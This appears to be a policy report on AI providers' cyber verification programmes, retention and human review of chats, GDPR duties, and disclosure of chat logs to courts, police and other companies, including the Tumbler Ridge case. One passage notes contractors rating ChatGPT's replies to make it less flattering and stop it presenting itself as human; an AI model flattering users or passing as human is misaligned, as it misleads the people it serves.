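OpenAI and Anthropic have put much of their effort into programmes that relax safeguards for people they have vetted. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and soon added more tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak. Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* describes Claude's equivalent programme, which has had three tiers since October.

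| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | organisations and individuals | malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | organisations, for up to 75 users | authorised break-in tests, exploit development |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | organisations, for up to 25 users | authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
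| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | organisations, and individuals aged 18 or over | malware analysis, code review, checking patches |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | organisations | advanced security tests, controlled vulnerability research |

To join Anthropic's lowest tier, an individual must show a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access requires much more, and Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, though high demand has caused delays. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar credential must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and supply a recent contract, report or client reference. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

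OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan and a hardware security key (a small physical device for logging in), and to pass an identity check. The check includes government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The key is a sensible precaution, since a verified account is more valuable to a thief than an ordinary one.

Members of Anthropic's and OpenAI's access programmes accept closer monitoring in return for fewer refusals. Anthropic requires data retention so that it can look for misuse, although organisations with an exemption can keep zero data retention for internal work. OpenAI's programme does not include zero data retention by default. Neither company promises that the blocks will stop. In an email to one applicant, Anthropic (2026) offered approved members a form for reporting suspected false positives and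 said its team would review the specific block.

The contract terms are nearly the opposite of a safe harbour. Under OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, the company can suspend an organisation's access at its sole discretion and without a refund. If someone uses the organisation's credentials to breach the terms and a third party makes a claim against OpenAI, the organisation must cover the cost, without the usual limit on liability. Anthropic can also withdraw access at its sole discretion when it sees activity that violates its policies.

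#### Who is left out

Independent researchers can apply only for the lowest tier of either programme. Anthropic's tier lets them use the newest models but doesn't cover exploit development or break-in tests. OpenAI also steers them towards defensive work, and for individuals it relaxes safeguards only on older models such as GPT-6 Sol. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps the standard safeguards unless the user belongs to an organisation with Daybreak Red. A freelancer may therefore have a worse tool than an equally skilled tester at a large firm.

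Students under 18 can't join OpenAI's programme. Older students can apply as individuals, but other schemes favour people with established positions. Anthropic has offered scientists an initial 10,000 places on a special plan, but only a principal investigator or equivalent at an academic or nonprofit institution can register. A doctoral student therefore needs a supervisor who is willing to register.

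Researchers can also be denied access because of where they are, even if they have good evidence that their work is honest. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and Anthropic bans accounts that it finds operating from countries it doesn't serve.

Some people fail the identity check. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reported that Anthropic had verified them instantly, but OpenAI rejected them even after its identity-checking service had confirmed who they were. Support staff said they could not escalate the case. This is one person's account, but it is consistent with OpenAI's help page, which says Support can neither override a failed verification nor give details of the checks behind it. OpenAI also removed some individuals' access after correcting a technical fault in its verification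 process. It apologised and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

The programmes also do little for people who study the model itself. Anthropic's programme relaxes only cybersecurity safeguards, so it wouldn't help someone testing whether users can get Claude to write scam messages or give dangerous medical advice. Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists. Researchers who red-team models for other harms still depend on bounties, invitations and the provider's tolerance.

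### What verification costs

Verification can reduce false alarms because it gives the provider information that isn't in the log. If criminals find it harder to pass the checks than professionals do, a suspicious request from a verified account is more likely to be legitimate than one from an unverified account, so the provider can allow more of the suspicious requests that verified accounts send.

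In exchange, the researcher gives up anonymity. Someone who wants to examine a provider's models may have to give that provider their legal name, a description of their work and a stored record of their prompts. The prompts can reveal an unpublished finding, including a flaw that the provider would rather keep quiet. A researcher can accept this when using a model to study a television, whose manufacturer doesn't see the logs, but it is more awkward when the research is about the model's provider.

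Verification also lets the company choose who examines it. Longpre and colleagues reported that researchers had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to get into the company's programmes. They therefore wanted companies to promise not to limit research on the grounds that it might go against their interests. OpenAI's participant terms contain no such promise. Researchers who need funding depend on companies in a similar way. Under the rules of its AI for Science programme, Anthropic chooses who receives free credits, and its decisions are final. None of the cases above involves OpenAI or Anthropic turning down an applicant for criticising it, but an applicant who is given no reasons would struggle to recognise such a refusal.

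Providers can reasonably reply that research programmes were already a common cover for fraudulent accounts when Anthropic tightened its checks on those programmes in February 2026. An exemption for anyone who claims to be a researcher would quickly attract resellers and distillers. Anthropic did not say how many of these accounts were fraudulent, so it is hard to judge whether the tighter checks are proportionate.

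This is a reason to check who researchers are, but the company they study doesn't necessarily have to do the checking. A university could verify its own staff and issue traceable keys, and a provider could stop accepting keys from a university that repeatedly let resellers in. But universities might not want the work or the responsibility, and a university email address is weak proof if educational accounts are already a common disguise. Researchers without an institution would need another body to vouch for them.

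Some researchers avoid the problem by using open-weight models, which they can run on their own computers. Longpre and colleagues noted in 2024 that Meta's Llama models were popular for red-teaming partly because nobody could close the researcher's account. According to VPNLab.io, people who check what their devices send to manufacturers are now moving to local models too. A local model may work well enough for studying a device, but a researcher who wants to know whether Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra is safe has to test that model, which requires an account.

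## What is kept about users, for how long, and who can read it?

Someone can ask Claude about a rash in Anthropic's own app, on a clinic's website or in software that an employer runs through a cloud platform. The route determines how long a company keeps the question and who may read it, although an automated flag can override the usual rules.

### How long providers keep content

The retention periods below come from the companies that hold the data. OpenAI's *US privacy policy*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* cover consumer chat. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* covers the Claude API, and OpenAI, Google, Google Cloud and Microsoft publish the rest in their developer documentation.

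| Product | Ordinary content | Longer periods | Page dated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (US) | until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | content behind a ban, with no stated limit | May 2026 |
| Claude apps | until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | flagged chats 2 years, safety scores 7 years | undated |
| Gemini apps | 18 months by default, or 72 hours with saving turned off | chats that human reviewers have read, 3 years | May 2026 |
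| OpenAI API | up to 30 days | as law or safety requires | undated |
| Claude API | up to 30 days | flagged content 2 years, safety scores 7 years | undated |
| Gemini API | 55 days | none stated | undated |
| Most Google models on Google Cloud | not logged for monitoring unless flagged | flagged prompts 90 days | undated |
| OpenAI models on Azure | not stored for automated review | samples for human review, with no stated limit | October 2025 |

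Deleting a chat doesn't always delete every copy. If users let Anthropic train on their chats, it may keep de-identified copies for up to five years. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before outside reviewers read them, and keeps those copies even if the user deletes the original. Disconnecting a chat hides the user's name from the reviewer, but it also means the user can't find the copy and have it removed.

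Some API features have their own retention rules. OpenAI stores uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they expire, but keeps no abuse-monitoring log of audio that customers send for transcription. Anthropic tells developers in *API and data retention* that it keeps no conversation content by default except for its strongest models. Its privacy page, however, allows it to keep all API content for up to 30 days, so a careful customer would plan for 30 days.

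On cloud platforms, the retention policy can also depend on which version of a product the customer bought. Google Cloud sells one version of Claude that Anthropic manages, under Anthropic's retention policy, and another that Google manages, under Google's. Anthropic also handles the data when customers use Claude through Microsoft Foundry, but not when they use it through Bedrock.

#### What "zero" leaves out

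Even for customers with zero data retention, a provider can keep some content. OpenAI makes a narrow exception for suspected images of child sexual abuse, which a person then checks. Anthropic makes a much wider exception and may keep the inputs and outputs of any flagged session for up to two years. It also keeps the results of its safety classifiers for these customers.

OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a customer for specific models if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must notify the customer in writing, and its staff may then read flagged content. Anthropic's 30-day minimum for its strongest models normally overrides zero retention too.

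A customer can lose the protection of zero retention by accident, by using a feature it doesn't cover. Anthropic's code execution feature, for example, keeps data for up to 30 days, and Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block such features. A programmer who turns one on may not realise that the company's usual promise to its clients no longer holds.

Microsoft lets approved customers check whether it has turned off storage for abuse monitoring. If it has, the customer's Azure settings show a field called "ContentLogging" with the value "false". This is better evidence than a contract term, but the customer still has to trust that the field is accurate.

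#### What a flag changes

Anthropic normally deletes API content within 30 days, but if a classifier flags a conversation, Anthropic may keep the conversation for two years and the classifier's score for seven. If a classifier wrongly flags a nurse's question about overdoses, for example, the score may remain on file for five years after the conversation is deleted. During that time, nobody can check the score against the conversation.

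Heavy users are more likely to have something kept by mistake, because even a low error rate can produce errors over thousands of requests. Anthropic doesn't specify which classifiers trigger the longer retention period, so it is hard to say how often this happens.

Legal duties can also delay deletion. In November 2025, for example, The New York Times was demanding 20 million ChatGPT conversations, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025).

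Companies often keep metadata longer than the conversation itself. Google keeps information about how often someone uses Gemini until that person deletes their Google account. OpenAI keeps a record of each request to erase data so that it can prove it complied. API customers can have OpenAI store their content in a chosen region, such as Europe, but account details and usage statistics may still go elsewhere.

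### Who reads conversations

Software checks far more conversations than people do. A person normally reads one only if it shows signs of abuse or the company wants to improve its model.

#### Safety review

Anthropic says its employees can't open consumer conversations by default, unless users share them as feedback or the company needs to review them to enforce its rules. In the second case, only designated members of its safety team may read them. A Google employee may look at a Gemini API project that "consistently exhibits suspicious activity". Microsoft's reviewers use secured computers to look up individual requests, and those who review data from the European Economic Area must be located there. AWS says that some developers require Amazon to carry out human review before customers can use their models on Bedrock.

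Large customers can often avoid human review. Google Cloud exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from prompt logging for most of its own models, and from human review for its "Frontier Models". Customers who accept the standard online terms get neither exemption. Google Cloud previously let them apply for an exemption with a form, but its current page no longer mentions this option. A provider may reasonably trust a company it knows well, but a large company can have millions of users the provider doesn't know, so contract size is a rough guide to the risk.

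#### Quality review

People may read a user's conversation even if nothing in it looks suspicious. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* on 14 September 2026 that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation. Cox had seen internal documents and real prompts. The contractors rate ChatGPT's replies to make it less flattering and stop it from presenting itself as human. They don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but the company acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

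Along with the conversation, the contractors may see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which can include hobbies, background and possibly location, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), a second-hand account of Cox's article. Such a summary could identify someone in a small town even without a name.

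Tech Times UK also reports that Project Lily is separate from the teams that look for threats of harm or self-harm. The difference matters because users can refuse only one of these kinds of review. ChatGPT users can opt out of having their content used to improve the models, but OpenAI still monitors it for misuse. Similarly, if users turn off the setting that saves their chats with Google's AI, reviewers can't use future chats to improve Google's services unless the user sends feedback, but they may still read those chats to protect Google, its users and the public.

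Project Lily concerns ChatGPT, not OpenAI's API, where customers would have to opt in to such use. But not every API has this protection. In a 2025 version of its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, Google told developers not to send sensitive, confidential or personal information to the unpaid service, because reviewers may read it after Google disconnects it from the developer's account.

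### People who never agreed

The traveller who types a question into the booking assistant has no contract with OpenAI, and OpenAI's privacy policy doesn't cover what the travel company sends through the API. Under its standard data processing addendum, in force since January 2026, OpenAI handles this data on the travel company's behalf. The travel company promises that it has given all the notices and obtained all the consents the law requires.

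If the traveller asks OpenAI to delete the conversation, OpenAI can redirect the request to the travel company. OpenAI promises to help its customers answer such requests as far as possible. But the traveller first has to find out that OpenAI is involved, and the travel company has to know what is in OpenAI's logs. The travel company may also have its own copy. If it uses the Gemini API, Google stores logs for the developer's use, separately from its abuse-monitoring logs. According to Google's *Data logging and sharing*, these developer logs are on by default for much of the API in projects created since 26 October 2026.

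The traveller chooses to type the question, but it can also reveal information about other people. If the traveller mentions that a friend uses a wheelchair and needs a hotel with a lift, both companies receive the friend's health information without the friend knowing. Under OpenAI's addendum, customers are not meant to send sensitive data "unless the user includes it unexpectedly", but a company running a travel assistant can expect questions about accessibility.

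### What data-protection law asks

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the main European law on personal data. It protects people rather than companies, so it covers the traveller and the friend but not the travel company's trade secrets. Its duties fall mainly on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, rather than on a processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf.

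OpenAI's addendum makes the company a processor that uses personal data only to deliver its service. However, OpenAI says it needs its abuse logs to enforce its own policies. Under the GDPR, a processor that chooses its own purpose for using data becomes a controller for that use. OpenAI could reply that preventing abuse is part of delivering the service and that customers agree to this in the contract. If that argument fails, OpenAI owes duties directly to the traveller.

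#### A lawful basis

A controller needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data. For detecting abuse, Google relies on legitimate interests, as Anthropic did in an earlier version of its *Privacy Policy*. This ground doesn't require the person's consent, though they can object. The controller must have a genuine interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the person's rights don't outweigh it.

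Providers clearly have a genuine interest in preventing fraud and violence, but the GDPR requires an additional condition, such as explicit consent, for using data about health, religion, sexuality and similar matters. A provider could ask its users for that consent, but it has no practical way of asking the people they mention, such as a friend who uses a wheelchair. The GDPR also normally requires a controller to tell people when it gets their data from someone else, unless this would take disproportionate effort. A provider with millions of users would presumably invoke that exception.

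#### Data minimisation and purpose limitation

Data minimisation means that a controller may use only the data it needs, and a related rule limits how long it may keep that data. Google's longest blanket retention period, 55 days for all prompts and answers on the Gemini API, is harder to defend because Google Cloud logs prompts to most of its models only after a classifier has found something suspicious. If that is good enough for businesses on Google Cloud, it is not obvious why Google needs to keep everything on the Gemini API. Google might answer that anyone can quickly get a Gemini API key, so it needs to look for patterns across unfamiliar accounts.

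Purpose limitation is the rule that a company may not freely reuse data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. Google promises to use the Gemini API's abuse logs only to enforce its policies and not to train any models. Anthropic, by contrast, may use flagged conversations from its consumer apps to improve its safety models and "advance our safety research", even if users have refused to let it train on their chats, according to its *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*. Training a better abuse detector is close to the original purpose, but safety research is much broader, and some of it could have little to do with why a conversation was flagged.

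#### Automated decisions

The GDPR gives people a right not to face decisions made solely by machines if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. Losing an account that a freelance programmer needs for work could be serious enough, though one refused answer probably isn't. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can then usually demand human review and contest the result.

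A brief review by an employee may not satisfy this rule. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. It treated the closures as automated decisions because Uber hadn't shown that its staff's involvement was more than symbolic. The same reasoning could apply to a model provider whose reviewers approve nearly every ban its software recommends.

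In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority took the best-known European action against a chatbot when it temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. The authority cited the data OpenAI had used for training, the lack of age checks and a leak of users' conversations and payment details, but it did not rule on abuse monitoring.

### Harms with evidence behind them

Chat users have repeatedly had conversations exposed. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) reported that in July 2024 an engineer pointed out that ChatGPT's Mac app stored conversations unencrypted on the user's computer. A researcher later collected nearly 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that Google had indexed, according to 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*. Users had shared these conversations and ticked a box that let search engines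 find them. OpenAI removed the option. *Oddest ChatGPT leaks yet* (Belanger, 2025) described private prompts turning up in a Google tool that website owners use to monitor search traffic.

None of these conversations came from abuse-monitoring logs, so the incidents are only indirect evidence about the risk of keeping such logs. They show that companies handling a great deal of private text make mistakes with it. Longer retention makes a break-in worse because there is more to steal. With steady traffic, a 55-day log holds nearly twice as much as a 30-day log. Google Cloud customers who encrypt data with their own keys can't use those keys to protect the abuse logs.

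There is direct evidence that staff see private, even intimate, information. Besides Project Lily, Fortune (2025) reported that contractors saw personal information in conversations with Meta's chatbots. Meta replied that it intentionally limits what contractors see, but that they may access certain personal information for work on personalisation. These reports don't show how often reviewers recognise someone or pass anything on.

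Self-censorship is harder to measure because the evidence is the questions people didn't ask. In a survey of 300 US ChatGPT users, 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, and participants doubted their conversations would stay private. Yet nearly half had discussed health with ChatGPT, and over a third had discussed their finances. Worry evidently didn't stop these people from raising the subjects, though they may have left out details. The survey also couldn't include anyone who had avoided ChatGPT altogether because of privacy concerns.

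A study of Wikipedia provides better evidence that surveillance changes behaviour. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared visits to 48 articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after the June 2013 revelations about US government surveillance, and found a significant drop. But Wikipedia's readers had reason to fear a government, and people may worry less about a company that wants to keep them as customers.

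### The case for keeping records

Providers respond that unmonitored access also harms people who never consented to it. The 25,000 people who unknowingly talked to Claude on dating apps had no say in how Anthropic monitored the studio behind the apps. Zero retention protects a customer's secrets but puts part of the risk on people like them.

Human review can also protect the customer. Microsoft warns that its detection may be less accurate without it, and a less accurate system can flag innocent customers as well as miss abuse. If automated checks find signs of severe or repeated abuse in an account without human review, Microsoft may limit access or ask the customer to turn review on. A wrongly flagged customer might then want an employee to read the conversations, but if the provider has deleted them, it has less evidence to correct its mistake.

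These arguments justify keeping some records, but not for any particular number of days. The experiments on cross-request detection showed that earlier requests help to expose an abuser, but did not test how quickly they become less useful as they age. Providers could measure this from their closed cases by counting how often the decisive evidence was more than a week or a month old. If almost none of it was older than 30 days, Google would have little reason to keep every Gemini API prompt for 55 days.

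## When do usage records reach courts, police, governments and other companies?

A provider that keeps usage records to catch abusers may have to hand them over for other purposes. A court can order it to keep or produce them, and police can demand them with a warrant. The provider may also choose to share records, for instance if it believes a user is about to hurt someone.

### Courts

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, claiming that the company had trained its models on the newspaper's articles without permission. A federal court in New York now hears the case together with other copyright suits, 16 in all according to National Law Review (2026). Users' conversations are evidence because they can show whether ChatGPT reproduces articles for them.

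In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT logs indefinitely, including chats that users had deleted. The publishers had requested this days earlier, arguing that evidence was disappearing. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to abandon long-standing privacy norms. According to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*, District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection and pointed out that OpenAI's user agreement allowed it to keep data as part of a legal process.

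The order also covered ordinary API content, which OpenAI would normally have deleted within 30 days. It exempted ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, and API customers with zero data retention. If a travel company on the standard API had promised its travellers that OpenAI would delete their questions within 30 days, the order would have made that promise false, even though neither the company nor the travellers were involved in the lawsuit.

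OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, after the two sides agreed to drop it. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved under the order, and to continue saving chats from accounts the publishers had identified.

By then the publishers were also asking to read 20 million conversations, which OpenAI had sampled at random from those dated December 2022 to November 2024. This demand was narrower than the preservation order because it excluded API customers and ChatGPT's Business, Enterprise and Edu customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work, but on 7 November Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample.

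The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* reports that Wang also considered the logs relevant to OpenAI's defence, because the company had accused the Times of manipulating its evidence. This helps explain the wider demand. A search for matching text would find copied articles, but the other conversations are needed to show how rare they are in ordinary use.

Wang refused to reconsider in December. She found that OpenAI had not shown a risk to users' privacy, given that it would remove identifying details and a protective order restricted the use of the logs (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025)). Stein upheld the ruling on 5 January 2026 (ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). The safeguards make it unlikely that any particular user will be harmed, but some of the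 20 million conversations will probably identify their writers even without names.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before the company installed a filter against reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). The publishers had also begun to seek deleted chats (Belanger, *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*, 2026). In July, they asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting logs and hiding tools that could search them (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). In early November, both sides were waiting for a summary judgment, a ruling without a full trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

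Most civil cases that involve chats are much smaller, such as a divorce in which one spouse wants the other's conversations. OpenAI (2026) promises to notify users before it discloses anything in such a case, where legally possible and appropriate. The US Stored Communications Act of 1986 stops email and storage services from giving the content of messages to private parties who have only a civil subpoena, but lawyers disagree about whether the act covers conversations with a chatbot.

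### What police can demand

In the United States, police normally need a subpoena or a court order to get a user's name and email address, and a search warrant to get prompts and answers. Under its 2026 policy, OpenAI (2025) answers government requests only if they come with valid legal process or it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Police can also ask a provider to preserve an account's data for 90 days while they obtain legal process, which can stop routine deletion.

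The counts below come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, OpenAI's earlier reports for 2024 and 2025, and a report by Anthropic.

| Provider and period | Requests for account details | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

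OpenAI's total rose from 71 to 794 in 18 months, which is still very few for a company with hundreds of millions of users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for content but only one of the ten emergency requests. Anthropic provided account details in seven cases out of 20. The cases in which they disclosed nothing suggest that the companies check the requests they receive, though some requests may have concerned accounts that didn't exist.

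Anthropic tells users about a request unless it believes the law forbids this or there is an emergency. It also encourages agencies to go to the business customer where possible. Police who want a traveller's questions to the booking assistant may therefore get them from the travel company, and that request would not appear in Anthropic's figures.

### What providers tell police unasked

US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they find it, but doesn't require them to search for it. If the government made companies search, courts might treat the searches as the government's own and require a warrant. The reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit that forwards them to police. OpenAI says they can include the material itself and information about the user and the child. It filed 126,597 reports in the first half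 of 2026, about 160 times the number of government requests it received. Several reports can concern one user.

Providers have more discretion over threats of violence. OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement from July to September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). OpenAI gave no breakdown, and Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that it also gave no earlier figure for comparison. Police sent OpenAI 146 requests for content in the previous six months, so OpenAI may now start more of these contacts than the police do.

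In 2026, a referral from OpenAI to the FBI led to an arrest in Florida. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which draws on USA Today, describes a 25-year-old man who told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. After OpenAI reported him, federal agents in May gave the local sheriff two months of his messages, but not ChatGPT's replies. Officers found the woman, who had kept screenshots of threats he had sent her directly. They arrested him that month, and in August he pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking, in return for eight years' probation and no prison time.

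Anthropic reported two users to police within six weeks in autumn 2026, according to Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026). One had allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. Brinsa, a consultant, criticises Anthropic for not publishing the threshold it applied.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before committing suicide. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier, after it set off systems that scan for misuse, including use that may further violence (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026)).

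Employees then considered telling the police. CP24 (2026) reported that OpenAI's published rule at the time allowed a referral if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning". Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* cites The Wall Street Journal's report that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. Edelson, a law firm that represents plaintiffs, has an interest in how the decision looks.

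After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered a second account that its existing system for recognising returning banned users had missed. The ban therefore hadn't kept the attacker off ChatGPT, and it had left OpenAI with no further activity to monitor on the one account it knew to be worrying.

#### What OpenAI changed

The test for a referral that OpenAI published in April 2026 is still an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", but reviewers can now infer that risk without the user mentioning a target, a method and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the Tumbler Ridge account if it found it today. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban.

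According to the letter, OpenAI had been revising its criteria for several months. If the new criteria were in place before the attack, applying them to people OpenAI had already banned for violence might have led to a referral in time. O'Leary's commitments don't include a review of old cases.

#### Should the threshold be lower still?

A provider may be the only one who has read a threat, but police can compare it with information the provider doesn't have, such as earlier emergency calls or access to guns. British Columbia's government sued OpenAI in California in September, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's federal police force, "could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*). A call might have been enough, but police would have been acting eight months before the attack, on conversations in which OpenAI's reviewers saw no imminent plan.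 In the Florida case, police had a named victim who could confirm the danger.

The main argument against mandatory reporting is that police would visit many innocent people. If 500 of a service's 500 million users were planning an attack, a rule that caught 450 of them and wrongly flagged 0.01% of everyone else would send police about 50,000 reports on harmless people. OpenAI had worried about "over-enforcement", for example that officers arriving unannounced could harm a young person. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research group, adds that mandatory reporting would make companies disclose private conversations on a large scale, and that it applies only when harm is already close. People frightened by their own violent thoughts might also stop talking about them.

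More reports would also need more reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read.

American law may also limit what providers can volunteer to the police. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, a provider can share content in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, but it needs another exception to report a vaguer concern. User consent is one such exception, and a provider could argue that users consented by accepting the privacy policy.

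Dropping the requirement for a target, a method and a time seems reasonable, because few people would type out all three. It is much harder to judge whether 200 referrals a quarter is too many or too few, because that depends on how many led police to a real danger. OpenAI could include that number in the Community Safety Report it plans for 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*).

#### What Canada's government did

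Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, met OpenAI's chief executive in late February. According to CIPPIC, a technology-law clinic, the two reportedly discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged chats and decide whether to tell the police. The company would no longer make that decision, but more people would see private conversations.

In June, the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, which would regulate social media and chatbots. The text published by Parliament contains no explicit duty to call the police. Chatbot operators would have to tell a new regulator what criteria, "if any", they use for notifying the police, how often they notified them and in what circumstances. They would publish most of this, but not the circumstances. If a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to break off the conversation and direct the user to a crisis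 service with human staff. The government could add measures for such situations by regulation, and these might in principle include notifying the police.

Bill C-34's crisis provision requires companies only to direct the user to outside services. An opinion article, The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, interprets it as requiring companies to refer conversations to those services, possibly including the police. The article's other concern is how companies will react to having to disclose their criteria for contacting the police. This is more plausible, since a company that has to report its numbers may prefer to be seen doing too much. Fines could reach 5% of worldwide revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater, according to Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026).

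The bill was still far from becoming law when Prime Minister Mark Carney said in late September that Parliament would take up AI safety that autumn. It wasn't clear whether he meant this bill or a separate law (CityNews, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026). By then, OpenAI also faced 30 new lawsuits over the shooting (Dupré, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, 2026).

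The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires a hosting service to promptly inform the authorities if it comes to suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. Canada's bill leaves out this kind of duty. OpenAI publishes transparency reports under the EU Act, but that doesn't settle whether the company "hosts" a user's private chats.

### Security agencies

Providers tell governments about spies, hackers and distillers both publicly and privately. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI publicly described accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement and a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister (Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026)). Privately, Anthropic gave the authorities technical indicators from the distillation campaigns, and OpenAI briefed a committee of Congress on DeepSeek. A technical indicator is a detail that helps others recognise the same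 actor, such as a network address, a web domain or a piece of malware. Outsiders can't see how often providers share conversations along with the indicators.

No general federal law in the United States makes a provider report that a customer misused or copied its model. (Rules on reporting serious safety incidents are separate.) The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to volunteer such information by protecting them from lawsuits when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or each other. To qualify, they must first remove personal information that they know has no direct connection with the threat. The protection fits a stolen API key or a hacking campaign well, but it is less clear that it fits distillation by a customer who paid for every answer. The Act expires unless Congress renews it, and Congress let it lapse for six weeks in late 2025.

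The US government can also demand data in secret. It can use national security letters to get limited information about a user's identity, and orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to get content. Companies are allowed to publish the number of these demands only in broad ranges. Anthropic reported between 0 and 99 for 2024.

The EU's GDPR lets a company report a possible crime to the competent authority as a legitimate interest, but regularly supplying users' data would be harder to justify on that basis. An order from an American court or agency doesn't by itself justify sending Europeans' data to the United States. The company needs an international agreement or another ground that the GDPR accepts. Rules that apply from August 2026 make demands within the EU easier by letting authorities in one member state directly order certain online services in another to produce data,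 normally within ten days.

### Other companies

A user banned by one provider can open an account with another the same day, so providers have good reason to share information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, announced an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Anthropic has said that it shares indicators of distillation with other AI developers and cloud companies.

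Useful indicators include the network addresses and email domains that a reseller uses, the template behind its prompts, and the pattern in which its accounts appear and become active. Companies can share a template or a timing pattern without naming anyone, but an email address or a payment-card number identifies a person. Scrambling it into a code does little to change that, because any company that holds the same address or number can produce the same code and find the match.

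Social media companies have exchanged such signals about child abuse since 2023 through a programme called Lantern. Its organisers tell members to treat a signal as a clue and investigate for themselves. AI providers would need the same rule. Otherwise, a second company could ban a user solely because of the first company's tip, and the first could mistake that ban for independent confirmation.

#### Competition law

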